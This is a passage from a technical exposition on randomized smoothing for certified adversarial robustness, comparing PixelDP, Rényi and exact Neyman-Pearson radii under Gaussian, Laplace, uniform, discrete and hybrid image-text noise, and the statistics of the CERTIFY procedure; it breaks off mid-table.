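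Tight certificates can still be hard to compute for some kinds of noise, because the theorem needs the value of H at the right orders. Computing H(β) requires the probability that the likelihood ratio exceeds β, which the Neyman-Pearson method also needs. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, call the full set of hockey-stick constraints infeasible in practice. They report that Dvijotham and colleagues found these divergences hard to estimate in general and used them only for Gaussian noise, while Rényi and Kullback-Leibler divergences were easy to compute for many kinds of noise. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* recommends hockey-stick divergences wherever possible and Rényi divergences of all orders otherwise.

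The mathematics was known before its connection to privacy. According to Saxena et al., Dvijotham et al. and Zhang et al. both derived guarantees in 2020 that resemble the conversion from a profile to a trade-off function, but neither group related them to differential privacy.

### Where PixelDP loses its radius

The full privacy profile gives the exact radius, so differential privacy itself doesn't make PixelDP loose. PixelDP loses radius because its proof uses the classical calibration instead of the exact δ(ε), and because it uses the same ε for both classes. Replacing these choices one at a time in the running example shows how much radius each one loses.

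| Version of the proof | ε for class A | ε for class B | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP as published | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.390σ |
| Exact δ at the same ε | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.790σ |
| Exact δ at the best shared ε | 0 | 0 | 1.049σ |
| Exact δ with one ε per class | −0.82 | 0.82 | 1.282σ |

The classical calibration gives a simple but loose upper bound on δ. At a distance of 0.390σ and ε = 0.94, the bound is 0.069, while the exact value is 0.0016, about 40 times smaller. Replacing the bound with the exact δ, with no other change, doubles the radius.

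The calibration also rules out the best shared value of ε. It contains ε in the denominator, so as ε approaches 0 it demands unlimited noise for any fixed radius. The exact profile has no such problem at ε = 0, where it equals the total variation distance, 2Φ(μ/2) − 1. PixelDP's robustness condition then becomes p_A − p_B > 2δ(0). In the running example, this means that the total variation distance must be below 0.4, so Φ(μ/2) must be below 0.7, which gives the radius

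R = 2σ · Φ⁻¹(0.7) = 1.049σ

The best shared value of ε here is zero, a compromise between the negative ε that gives the strongest bound for class A and the corresponding positive ε that gives the strongest bound for class B. At a radius of 1.049σ, the shared pair allows both classes to have a probability of 0.5, but the least robust classifier still gives class A a probability of 0.59.

Together, the two choices reduce the certified radius by 0.892σ. Replacing the calibration recovers 0.659σ of this, or 74 percent, and choosing ε separately for each class recovers the remaining 0.233σ. These proportions apply to p_A = 0.9. At higher probabilities, sharing ε reduces the radius much more, because the best values of ε for the two classes are further apart.

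### What a single Rényi order discards

A Rényi divergence also comes from the trade-off function, but it averages over the whole curve. Let r be the likelihood ratio, perturbed over clean. For α above 1, the α-th moment of r is a weighted sum of hockey-stick divergences:

E_clean[r^α] − 1 = α(α − 1) · ∫₀^∞ β^(α−2) · (H(β) − max(1 − β, 0)) dβ

The worst case for one class depends on H at a single order. A limit on the integral restricts only the overall size of H, so a distribution can exceed the Gaussian's value at that order if its values at other orders are small enough.

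At the edge of the Rényi certificate in the running example, a distance of 1.032σ, the shifted Gaussian has a Rényi divergence of 0.777 from the clean one at the best order, α = 1.46. Another distribution with the same divergence produces a tie between the classes. Its density is 5/9 of the clean density where the base classifier outputs class A and 5 times the clean density where it outputs class B. The table compares the hockey-stick divergences of the two distributions from the clean Gaussian.

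| Order β | Shifted Gaussian | Distribution that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.400 |
| 2.2 | 0.181 | 0.280 |
| 5 | 0.054 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0 |

The shifted Gaussian has points with arbitrarily large likelihood ratios, and these contribute much of its Rényi divergence. The tie distribution has no ratio above 5, so it can move more probability to class B for the same Rényi divergence. A hockey-stick limit at order 2.2 would exclude the tie distribution, because its value of 0.280 is well above the limit of 0.181. The Rényi limit allows it because its Rényi integral equals the shifted Gaussian's.

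The choice of the Rényi order α changes the weights in the integral, but unlike a hockey-stick divergence, a Rényi divergence of any single order never puts all its weight on one threshold. *Extensions and Limitations of Randomized Smoothing for Robustness Guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) extended the work of Li and colleagues by studying how the choice of divergence affects the guarantee.

### The radii side by side

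The table gives the radius from each proof, and its share of the exact radius, at two values of p_A with p_B = 1 − p_A. All values are calculated from the formulas, not taken from experiments. The row for one exact pair uses the exact Gaussian profile with the same ε for both classes.

| Proof | Radius at p_A = 0.9 | Share | Radius at p_A = 0.99 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 0.390σ | 30% | 0.555σ | 24% |
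| Kullback-Leibler | 1.011σ | 79% | 1.797σ | 77% |
| Best Rényi order | 1.032σ | 81% | 1.908σ | 82% |
| One exact (ε, δ) pair | 1.049σ | 82% | 1.318σ | 57% |
| Exact (Neyman-Pearson) | 1.282σ | 100% | 2.326σ | 100% |

At p_A = 0.9, one exact privacy guarantee is slightly better than the best Rényi order, so the early advantage of the Rényi proof over PixelDP was largely due to the classical calibration. At p_A = 0.99 the Rényi proof is clearly better than any single pair. (For the single pair at 0.99, every ε from 0 to 0.5 gives the same radius to within 0.001σ.)

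### The limits for uncertain and confident classifiers

Suppose first that p_A is only slightly above one half, and write it as ½ + x. Near one half, Φ⁻¹ has slope √(2π), so the exact radius is about √(2π) · xσ. For the Rényi certificate, the generalised mean M satisfies 2M ≈ 1 − 2αx², so

R² ≈ (2σ²/α) · 2αx² = 4x²σ²

The order α cancels, so in this limit every Rényi order and the Kullback-Leibler divergence give the same radius, 2xσ. This is 2/√(2π) = √(2/π), or about 80 percent, of the exact radius.

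One exact pair loses no radius in this limit. The best ε for class A at the edge of the radius is −μ²/2, which approaches 0 as the radius shrinks, so both classes need nearly the same ε. But the share of the radius that PixelDP keeps falls to zero, because its condition requires ε to be below about 2x and the square root in its denominator grows without limit as the gap between the classes closes.

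Now let p_A approach 1, and write s for 1 − p_A. The exact radius grows like σ√(2 ln(1/s)). For a fixed order α, the Rényi radius satisfies

R² ≈ 2σ² · (ln(1/s)/α − ln 2/(α − 1))

The first term favours an α close to 1, but the second penalises it. The best compromise moves towards 1 as s shrinks, and substituting it gives

R ≈ σ · (√(2 ln(1/s)) − √(2 ln 2))

The second term is a constant, about 1.18, while the first grows without limit. The Rényi share therefore tends to 1, but very slowly. It is 82 percent at p_A = 0.99, 84 percent at 0.9999 and 86 percent at 0.999999. The absolute gap to the exact radius, however, keeps widening towards 1.18σ.

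The choice of order matters more here than in the running example. The Kullback-Leibler certificate fixes α at its limit of 1, and its squared radius grows like σ² ln(1/s), half as fast as the exact squared radius. Its share of the exact radius therefore falls towards 1/√2, or about 71 percent. PixelDP's share again tends to zero, because its radius never exceeds 0.570σ.

### The three formulas on one ImageNet classifier

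Cohen and colleagues applied the three formulas to the same ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. Any difference in the results therefore comes from the proofs alone, unlike in earlier comparisons, which used separately trained networks. The paper plots certified accuracy against radius and reports that the exact formula certifies more images than the other two.

The size of the effect follows from the class probability each formula requires. The next table, also calculated from the formulas, gives the smallest p_A that certifies a given radius at σ = 0.25 when p_B = 1 − p_A.

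| Radius | Exact | Best Rényi order | PixelDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.655 | 0.692 | 0.905 |
| 0.25 | 0.841 | 0.893 | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 0.977 | 0.993 | Impossible |

At radius 0.5, the exact formula certifies an image if the base classifier errs on at most 2.3 percent of noisy copies, while the Rényi formula allows only 0.7 percent. An image that just meets the Rényi requirement has an exact radius of 0.61, so the Rényi formula certifies only as many images at 0.5 as the exact formula does at 0.61. PixelDP loses much more radius, certifying only as many images at 0.1 as the exact formula does at about 0.33, and none beyond 0.143.

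## Laplace, uniform and discrete noise

For Gaussian noise, the Neyman-Pearson radius is the largest, the Rényi radius is second and the PixelDP radius is much smaller. With other noise, the Rényi and PixelDP radii can switch order, and one of them may give no certificate. These differences depend on the likelihood ratio, which is unbounded for Gaussian noise, bounded for Laplace noise and infinite at some points for uniform noise. For discrete noise, it takes only finitely many values.

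### Laplace noise and ℓ1 perturbations

The ℓ1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. The matching noise is Laplace noise of scale λ, which has a density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁/λ) and a standard deviation of √2 · λ per coordinate. By the triangle inequality, moving the centre of the noise by v changes ‖z‖₁ by at most ‖v‖₁ at any point. The likelihood ratio therefore always lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε, where

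ε = ‖v‖₁/λ

This is pure differential privacy, meaning that δ is zero. PixelDP's robustness condition then reduces to p_A > e^(2ε) p_B, which gives the radius

R = (λ/2) · ln(p_A/p_B)

For the Rényi certificate, Li and colleagues let the order α grow without limit. The divergence between the two clouds then approaches the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio, which is ε. The generalised mean M approaches p_B, so the least divergence that produces a tie approaches −ln(1 − p_A + p_B). The radius is

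R = −λ · ln(1 − p_A + p_B)

The exact radius has the same form as for Gaussian noise, with the distribution function F of Laplace noise of scale 1 in place of Φ:

R = (λ/2) · (F⁻¹(p_A) − F⁻¹(p_B))

If p_A is at least one half, this formula equals −(λ/2) · ln(4 p_B (1 − p_A)). It follows from a lower bound that Zhang and colleagues proved for all ℓ1 perturbations of a given size, applied once to class A and once to "not B". If p_A is below one half, F⁻¹(p_A) is ln(2p_A), and the formula becomes the pure-privacy radius.

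| p_A | p_B | Pure privacy | Rényi limit | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.099λ | 1.609λ | 1.609λ |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.549λ | 0.511λ | 0.570λ |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.693λ | 0.357λ | 0.693λ |

The Rényi limit is exact in the first row, and pure privacy is exact in the last. In the middle row, pure privacy gives a slightly larger radius than either the Rényi limit or the Rényi proof at its best finite order, which is near 4 and gives 0.541λ.

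Each proof leaves out a constraint that the other uses. In the first row, the privacy proof certifies radii only up to 1.099λ because it allows both classes to have a probability of 0.3 there. The Rényi proof rules this out by requiring the two probabilities to sum to 1. In the second row, the Rényi proof certifies radii only up to 0.511λ because it allows a three-way tie at one third each, for which class A's probability must fall to 0.56 of its original value. But under Laplace noise, no probability can fall below 0.60 of its original value at this distance. The Rényi limit restricts only how large the likelihood ratio can be, whereas the privacy inequality also restricts how small it can be.

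In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang and colleagues attribute the two-class radius, −λ ln(2(1 − p_A)), to Teng, Lee and Yuan (2019) and call it tight. Li and colleagues also report that a separate paper proved its tightness for two classes. A short argument confirms the result:

1. The ratio is at most e^ε, so the probability of "not A" on the perturbed input is at most e^ε (1 − p_A). This is below one half for every perturbation with ‖v‖₁ < −λ ln(2(1 − p_A)), so the radius is sound.
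2. Suppose that the adversary changes a single coordinate, and that the base classifier outputs class A wherever that coordinate of the noisy copy is below λF⁻¹(p_A), measured from the clean value. At the radius, the ratio equals e^ε throughout the rest of the space. "Not A" then has a probability of exactly one half, so no larger radius is possible.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) derives the same radius for a change to one coordinate, and warns that this calculation alone does not cover changes to several coordinates. The first step above does cover them and uses only pure privacy, so PixelDP's shortfall in the first row again comes from applying the inequality to class A and not to its complement.

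### Uniform noise

Uniform noise adds an independent random amount between −λ and λ to each coordinate. The noisy copies of the clean input x evenly fill a cube centered on x, and those of the perturbed input x + v evenly fill a cube of the same size centered on x + v. The likelihood ratio is 1 where the cubes overlap, 0 in the rest of the clean cube and infinite in the rest of the perturbed cube.

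Pure privacy gives no certificate here, because no finite e^ε bounds an infinite ratio. The Kullback-Leibler divergence and every Rényi divergence of order above 1 are infinite as well, even for a tiny perturbation. The total variation distance is still finite. It is the share of the clean cube that lies outside the perturbed one:

TV = 1 − (1 − |v₁|/2λ) · (1 − |v₂|/2λ) · … · (1 − |v_d|/2λ)

where d is the number of coordinates. This is at most ‖v‖₁/(2λ), with equality if only one coordinate changes. Class A cannot lose more than TV, so with two classes it keeps its majority as long as p_A − ‖v‖₁/(2λ) is above one half. The radius is

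R = 2λ · (p_A − ½)

or 0.8λ in the running example. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, derived it as a warm-up for discrete noise. With more classes, the runner-up can also gain as much as TV, which gives λ · (p_A − p_B).

The radius is tight because a classifier can output class A on the whole slab of the original cube that the perturbed cube doesn't cover. The radius can never exceed λ, however high p_A is. Lee and colleagues considered this limit a serious weakness and presented the uniform case only to illustrate the method. Total variation distance corresponds to differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = TV, so approximate differential privacy gives the exact radius for uniform noise even though pure differential privacy gives none.

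### The level-set and differential methods

The Neyman-Pearson lemma applies to any noise distribution, but in high dimensions the region where the likelihood ratio is below a threshold can have a complicated shape. Yang and colleagues proposed two ways to handle this problem.

The level-set method divides the region into pieces of constant clean density. If the noise density depends only on the ℓ2 norm, the points with a given clean density form a sphere around x, and the points where the perturbed density exceeds a given value form a ball around x + v. The part of the sphere inside the ball is a cap, whose area has a known formula. Adding up the caps over all spheres gives the region's probability on the clean input, and a similar sum gives its probability on the perturbed input.

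Certification starts with a table of the largest error rate that each candidate radius tolerates. For each radius, a binary search finds the threshold at which the region has a probability of one half on the perturbed input. The region's probability on the clean input is then the tolerated error rate. To certify an image, one looks up its error rate in the table. The result is exact only for noise with enough symmetry, such as noise with spherical or cubical level sets. For less symmetric noise, a calculation in one direction gives only an upper limit on the radius, because another direction may be worse.

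The differential method follows the error probability as the input moves. Let Γ(p) be the fastest rate at which any region of probability p can gain probability per unit of distance, over all directions. An error probability that starts at 1 − p_A needs at least a distance of dp/Γ(p) to grow from p to p + dp. It therefore cannot reach one half within

R = ∫ dp/Γ(p), from p = 1 − p_A to p = ½

This generalises the Lipschitz proof of the Gaussian radius. For Laplace noise, the calculation takes four steps:

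1. For an infinitesimal perturbation, the gain of a region is a linear function of the direction. Over all directions of ℓ1 norm 1, a linear function is largest at a corner of the ℓ1 ball, which is a change to a single coordinate.
2. When the centre of the noise moves along that coordinate, the density rises at a relative rate of 1/λ on one side of the centre and falls at the same rate on the other. Each side has probability one half.
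3. A region with probability p of at most one half gains most if it lies entirely on the rising side. Hence Γ(p) = p/λ.
4. The integral of λ/p from 1 − p_A to ½ is −λ ln(2(1 − p_A)), the exact radius.

The differential method is always sound but can be loose, because it lets the adversary choose a new worst region at every step, whereas the base classifier is fixed. For Laplace noise the same half-space stays the worst, so the bound is tight. The same holds whenever the coordinates of the noise are independent with a common symmetric density whose logarithm is concave. Against ℓ1 perturbations, the exact two-class radius is then the value below which one coordinate of the noise falls with probability p_A. This rule gives the Gaussian, Laplace and uniform radii. For one spherical noise that both methods can handle, Yang and colleagues found the differential method very slightly loose in 2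 and 4 dimensions and saw no looseness in 32 or 1,024.

The differential method also works for noise with dependent coordinates. If the density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖_∞/λ), where ‖z‖_∞ is the largest absolute coordinate, a small change to one coordinate affects the density only where that coordinate is the largest in absolute value. By symmetry, these points have total probability 1/d, and the density rises on half of them. The probability of any region therefore increases by at most 1/(2dλ) per unit of ℓ1 shift, so the radius against ℓ1 perturbations is at least 2dλ · (p_A − ½).

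### Which noise certifies most against ℓ1 perturbations

The scale λ means something different for each type of noise, so a fair comparison uses the same per-coordinate standard deviation σ for all of them. The table gives the exact two-class ℓ1 radius, calculated from the formulas.

| p_A | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.253σ | 0.158σ | 0.346σ |
| 0.9 | 1.282σ | 1.138σ | 1.386σ |
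| 0.99 | 2.326σ | 2.766σ | 1.697σ |

Uniform noise is best for uncertain predictions and worst for very confident ones. Yang and colleagues proved a general version of the first claim. They fixed the volumes of the sets on which the density exceeds each level and showed that, when p_A is barely above one half, the radius is largest if these sets are cubes for ℓ1 perturbations and balls for ℓ2 perturbations. The theorem does not extend to larger p_A.

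In their experiments, uniform noise gave the highest certified accuracy at every ℓ1 radius they reported, when they chose the best σ for each noise type and radius.

| ℓ1 radius | ImageNet, Laplace | ImageNet, uniform | CIFAR-10, Laplace | CIFAR-10, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 55% | 61% | 70% |
| 1 | 40% | 49% | 39% | 59% |
| 2 | 26% | 42% | 16% | 43% |
| 4 | 14% | 25% | 3% | 18% |

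The better radii explain only part of this lead. Yang and colleagues found that convolutional networks also learn more easily under uniform noise. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network reached the same accuracy on clean images under all three kinds of noise, while a wide residual network did clearly better under uniform noise. That advantage vanished when they rotated the noise vectors in pixel space but not the images. The advantage therefore depends on how the noise lines up with the pixel grid, which is not a factor in any of the certificates.

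The radii can also grow without any change to the noise or the classifier. *Improving L1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* uses the fact that every valid image has pixel values between 0 and 1. An adversary cannot make a white pixel whiter, so the certificate can exclude perturbations that would, which significantly increases the ℓ1 radii.

### Discrete data and the fractional knapsack

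Black-and-white pixels, words and molecular features are discrete, so they can't change by small continuous amounts. For such data, the natural measure of a perturbation's size is the number of features it changes, often called the ℓ0 norm. Lee and colleagues use noise that keeps each feature with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with another possible value chosen at random.

With this noise the likelihood ratio takes finitely many values. Features the adversary leaves unchanged do not affect it. A changed feature multiplies the ratio by a constant if the noisy copy has the perturbed value, divides it by the same constant if the copy has the clean value, and has no effect if the copy has a third value. The space therefore splits into a few regions of constant ratio, and the search for the worst base classifier needs only one unknown per region, the share of it assigned to class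 A.

This is a fractional knapsack problem in which p_A is the capacity to fill and the perturbed probability is the quantity to minimize. As in the proof of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the worst classifier assigns class A to the regions with the lowest ratio first. Usually only part of the last region is needed to reach p_A, so the classifier outputs class A there with a probability between 0 and 1. This is never necessary with Gaussian noise.

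Suppose each feature is a black or white pixel that flips with probability 0.2, and the adversary changes two pixels. The likelihood ratio depends on how many of these two pixels in the noisy copy match the perturbed image.

| Pixels matching the perturbed image | Clean probability | Ratio | Perturbed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 1/16 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.64 |

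With p_A = 0.9, class A fills the first region and takes 0.26 from the second. Its perturbed probability is 0.04 + 0.26 = 0.30, so two changed pixels can overturn the prediction. For one changed pixel there are two regions, with clean probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and ratios of 1/4 and 4. Class A fills the first and takes 0.1 from the second. Its perturbed probability is 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60, so the certificate covers one changed pixel.

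By symmetry, only the number of changed features matters, not which ones they are or what values they had. Lee and colleagues can therefore compute in advance the p_A required for each number of changes. In the example, one change requires a p_A above 0.875, and two changes require a p_A above 0.969.

Pure differential privacy, applied to "not A", gives the same requirements as the knapsack for up to three changes, because the worst classifier's errors then all fall in the region with the highest ratio. At four changes, some errors fall in the next region, and the knapsack allows errors on 0.725 percent of noisy copies, compared with 0.195 percent for privacy.

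*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) extends the greedy solution to certificates that use both p_A and p_B. The running time depends on the number of regions and on how easy their probabilities are to compute, so the paper focuses on keeping the number of regions small.

### Images and text together

Some classifiers, such as a safety filter that reads an image with a text prompt, take both continuous and discrete inputs. An adversary can change both at once. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* that separate certificates for the two inputs do not imply a joint certificate, even if the two noises are independent.

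The reason is that the likelihood ratio of the pair is the product of the two ratios. The worst classifier applies one threshold to this product, so the cut-off for the image depends on the text that the noise produced. Let the discrete noise have outcomes j with clean probability P_j, perturbed probability Q_j and ratio γ_j = Q_j/P_j, and let the image have Gaussian noise and a shift of μ. For a threshold k on the product, the cut-off along the direction of the image perturbation is

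c_j = (ln k − ln γ_j)/μ + μ/2

and the worst case follows from two sums:

p_A = Σ P_j · Φ(c_j)

lowest = Σ Q_j · Φ(c_j − μ)

The first sum increases continuously with k, so a simple search finds the only k that matches p_A. At that k, the second sum gives the exact worst case for that discrete change. Computing the certificate means repeating this for every discrete change within the budget, or for one representative if symmetry makes them all equivalent. The Gaussian part makes fractional regions unnecessary because it spreads each discrete ratio over a continuous range.

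We can combine the black-and-white pixel from the previous example with a Gaussian image. At p_A = 0.9, the separate certificates allow either one changed pixel or an image perturbation of 1.282σ. If the adversary makes both changes in full, the probability of class A can fall to about 0.27. With one changed pixel, the joint certificate allows an image perturbation of only 0.319σ.

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier for images with text. They collected 400 image-text pairs from a dataset of hateful memes in which the image and the text each pass as safe but the combination does not. The adversary could perturb the image and append tokens to the prompt. On 100 pairs for which at least one method gave a nontrivial certificate, the average image radius was 3.76 with one appended token, compared with 3.99 for a certificate that covers the image alone.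 The average number of certified tokens was 3.07, compared with 3.26 for the text alone.

These radii look large because the filter flags a pair as unsafe whenever the smoothed probability of "unsafe" exceeds 0.000046, instead of requiring a majority vote. At that threshold, the image radius is 3.91σ even if the base classifier flags only half of the noisy copies. But the filter also flags any harmless pair that the base classifier calls unsafe on more than about one noisy copy in 22,000. Even with this low threshold, the filter certified almost nothing for five or more appended tokens.

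As with uniform noise, some kinds of text noise produce outcomes that are possible for only one of the clean and perturbed inputs. If the noise replaces tokens with a mask symbol, the clean and perturbed versions of an appended text coincide only when every token is masked. With a masking probability of 0.25 and three tokens, that happens in 1.6 percent of noisy copies. Delattre and colleagues therefore replace tokens with random words, so that every outcome is possible for both versions.

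### Limits in high dimension

Many attacks limit the largest change to any single pixel, the ℓ∞ norm, instead of the total change. Smoothing certifies such attacks poorly. A perturbation that changes each of d coordinates by s has an ℓ2 norm of s√d, so the Gaussian radius against ℓ∞ perturbations is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√d

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. At σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and p_A = 0.9, uniform noise on a cube certifies a radius of 0.0006σ, about a fortieth of the Gaussian radius.

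In 2020, three groups studied whether some other noise could avoid this loss. Yang and colleagues proved the most general result. They call a smoothing scheme useful if it meets two conditions:

- Robustness: whenever a class has a probability of at least ½ + s at some input, it keeps at least ½ at every input within distance R.
- Accuracy: for any two inputs at a distance of 1 or more, there is some base classifier whose smoothed probabilities on them differ by at least ℓ.

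The second condition is weak because it excludes only noise so strong that no test could reliably tell two distant inputs apart, such as a black image and one with a white pixel, which are far apart in the ℓ∞ norm. By the theorem, if s is below a fixed fraction of ℓ, then R is at most a constant times 1/√d for ℓ∞ perturbations, and at most a constant that does not grow with the dimension for ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations.

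The proof treats smoothing as a map from each input to a distribution of noisy copies. Robustness requires nearby inputs to have distributions with a small total variation distance, and accuracy requires distant inputs to have clearly different distributions. A useful scheme therefore preserves distances up to constant factors. Cotype, a classical invariant of normed spaces, shows that for the ℓ∞ norm any map from inputs to distributions must distort distances by a factor that grows like √d.

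The theorem covers every noise distribution, including noise that varies from input to input. Gaussian noise already achieves the 1/√d rate, so no other noise can improve on it by more than a constant factor under these conditions. The theorem assumes two classes and a certificate that uses only the class probabilities, and the restriction on s excludes predictions with a probability close to 1. Yang and colleagues argue that the theorem carries over to existing certificates for several classes, because these bound the top two classes separately.

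The other two results are narrower, as Yang and colleagues describe them. Blum and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any noise that certifies ℓp perturbations with p above 2 must have large components. For example, to certify a change of 8/255 per pixel at p_A = 0.9 on a 224 by 224 image, Gaussian noise would need a σ of about 9.5, although pixel values range only from 0 to 1. Such noise would leave little of the image visible, but their theorem concerns only the size of the noise and does not prove that classification must fail. Kumar and colleagues proved that certain families of noise lose a factor that grows with the dimension when they certify ℓ∞ perturbations, which leaves open whether other noise could do better. Yang and colleagues answer that question for the margins their theorem covers.

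## Computing the radius from random samples

The radius formulas assume p_A is known, but for a neural network we can only estimate it by counting how often the network predicts class A on a finite number of noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues' CERTIFY procedure turns these counts into a certificate.

### The CERTIFY procedure

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input, and take the most frequent class as the guess for class A.
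2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies, and count how many it assigns to that class.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A that exceeds the true value with probability at most η = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

Step 3 uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934. For each candidate value of p_A, it computes the chance of a count at least as high as the observed one. The bound is the largest p_A for which this chance is at most η. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies are classified as A, the bound is 0.897 and the radius is 1.265σ, slightly below the 1.282σ that an exact p_A of 0.9 would give. With 900 of 1,000 copies the radius is 1.11σ, and with 90 of 100 it is 0.76σ.

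The second batch is necessary because the guessed class won the first one, so its count there tends to be too high. Suppose two classes each have a probability of exactly one half. In a single batch, each class has a chance of up to η of getting a bound above one half by luck, so the total chance of a false certificate is up to 2η. A fresh batch has no influence on the choice of class, so the chance stays at most η.

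The certificate remains sound even if the guess from the first batch is wrong. Only one class can have a probability above one half, so a valid lower bound above one half proves that the guess was right. A wrong guess therefore almost always ends in an abstention. With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.4, the guess is wrong on about 2 percent of runs.

CERTIFY uses 1 minus the lower bound on p_A as its upper bound on p_B. A separate estimate of p_B would need its own share of η, but it could give a larger radius when the errors are spread over several classes. CERTIFY also abstains whenever class A is the most likely class but has less than half of the probability.

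### What the failure probability covers

For any input, CERTIFY returns a wrong class or too large a radius with probability at most η. This probability is over the noise draws only, so the guarantee holds for every image, including one chosen by an adversary. But each image has its own chance of failure, so the guarantee allows ten false certificates on average over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The actual number is probably lower, because too high a bound on p_A makes the radius too large only if the base classifier is close to the worst case. A user cannot run CERTIFY several times and keep the largest radius, because each run adds another chance of failure.

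The guarantee also holds only for the ideal smoothed classifier g, whose probabilities are exact. A deployed system has to estimate g's answer from random samples. Cohen and colleagues do this with PREDICT, a procedure that takes less computation than certification. PREDICT returns the most frequent class if its lead over the runner-up is statistically significant, and otherwise abstains. An adversary who moves the input almost to the edge of the true radius can bring the two classes close to a tie, and PREDICT will then often abstain. On unattacked ImageNet images at σ = 0.25, it abstained 12 percent of the time with 100 samples per image and 1 percent with 10,000.

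### The sampling ceiling

Even if every noisy copy comes out as class A, the certified radius is finite. A classifier whose true probability for class A is p produces n unanimous copies with probability p^n. We can rule out p only if p^n is at most η, so the bound is

p_A ≥ η^(1/n)

and the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(η^(1/n))

For n = 100,000 and η = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the maximum radius is 3.81σ. This maximum grows slowly with more samples: a million give 4.35σ, and 5σ would take about 24 million. Cohen and colleagues write that 4σ requires roughly 100,000 samples, but by their formula it takes about 218,000. Reducing η to one in a million lowers the maximum for 100,000 samples only slightly, to 3.64σ.

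The ceiling explains why plots of certified accuracy suddenly drop to zero. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) reports standard certificates for a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25, for which the ceiling is 0.95. The network's certified accuracy was 46.8 percent at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1.

This limit on p_A affects the three certificates differently. The table gives the largest radius from each formula when all n copies agree, with η = 0.001 and p_B = 1 − p_A.

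| Noisy copies | PixelDP | Best Rényi order | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46σ | 1.21σ | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.56σ | 2.03σ | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.57σ | 2.67σ | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.57σ | 3.23σ | 3.81σ |

PixelDP cannot certify a radius above 0.570σ and nearly reaches that limit with 1,000 copies, so further sampling hardly helps. The Rényi and exact formulas have no fixed limit, so the number of samples limits the radius they can certify. A looser proof therefore requires more computing time to certify the same radius. The Rényi formula would need about 1.6 million unanimous copies to certify the 3.81σ that the exact formula certifies with 100,000.

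### Cheaper certificates with the same guarantee

On one graphics card in 2019, CERTIFY took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 of the 50,000 images usually used to test ImageNet classifiers. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 at 110 seconds each would take more than 1,500 hours.

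*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) reduces the computation needed without weakening the guarantee for each input. Its first improvement is to the confidence interval. The Clopper-Pearson bound never exceeds η^(1/n), so it cannot be wrong when the true p_A is higher than that. The procedure allows a failure probability of 0.001, but the actual probability is zero on these very stable inputs.

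Voráček makes the failure probability exactly η, rather than at most η, for every p_A by drawing a random number W between 0 and 1 for each interval. When all copies agree, the bound becomes (η/W)^(1/n), which is at least as high as the bound without W. The gain is usually small at 100,000 samples, where the median ceiling on the radius rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. But W does not depend on the image, and in one unanimous run in a thousand it is so small that the bound reaches 1 and the radius is infinite. The guarantee accounts for such runs, provided that nobody redraws W to get a better result.

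The larger saving comes from stopping early. Checking whether an image is robust at one particular radius may take only a few dozen copies, and the rest of the 100,000 are then wasted. If 100,000 copies are not enough to decide, one cannot simply draw more, because the first interval has already used up the whole failure probability η. Voráček solves both problems with a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every sample. With probability at least 1 − η, all of these intervals contain the true p_A, so one can stop at any time.

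One way to build such a sequence is to compute a new interval only when the sample size reaches a power of two, 2^k, and to give that interval a failure probability of η/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to η.

The other method uses a betting game. For each candidate value p, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next copy will be class A, at odds that would be fair if p were the true probability. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the money by 1/η is at most η. With η = 0.001, we can therefore reject p once the gambler has 1,000 units. The gambler splits the money according to the class frequencies so far, so the same bets work for every p.

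For example, certifying a radius of 0.5σ requires proof that p_A is above 0.69. If every copy is classified as A, the betting sequence needs 25 copies. A Clopper-Pearson interval with a sample size chosen in advance needs 19, so being able to stop at any time requires six more copies here.

Voráček compared both sequences with a method from *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021), which tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies in turn and gives each attempt a quarter of η. The table shows the average number of copies needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image is certifiably robust at a given radius.

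| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
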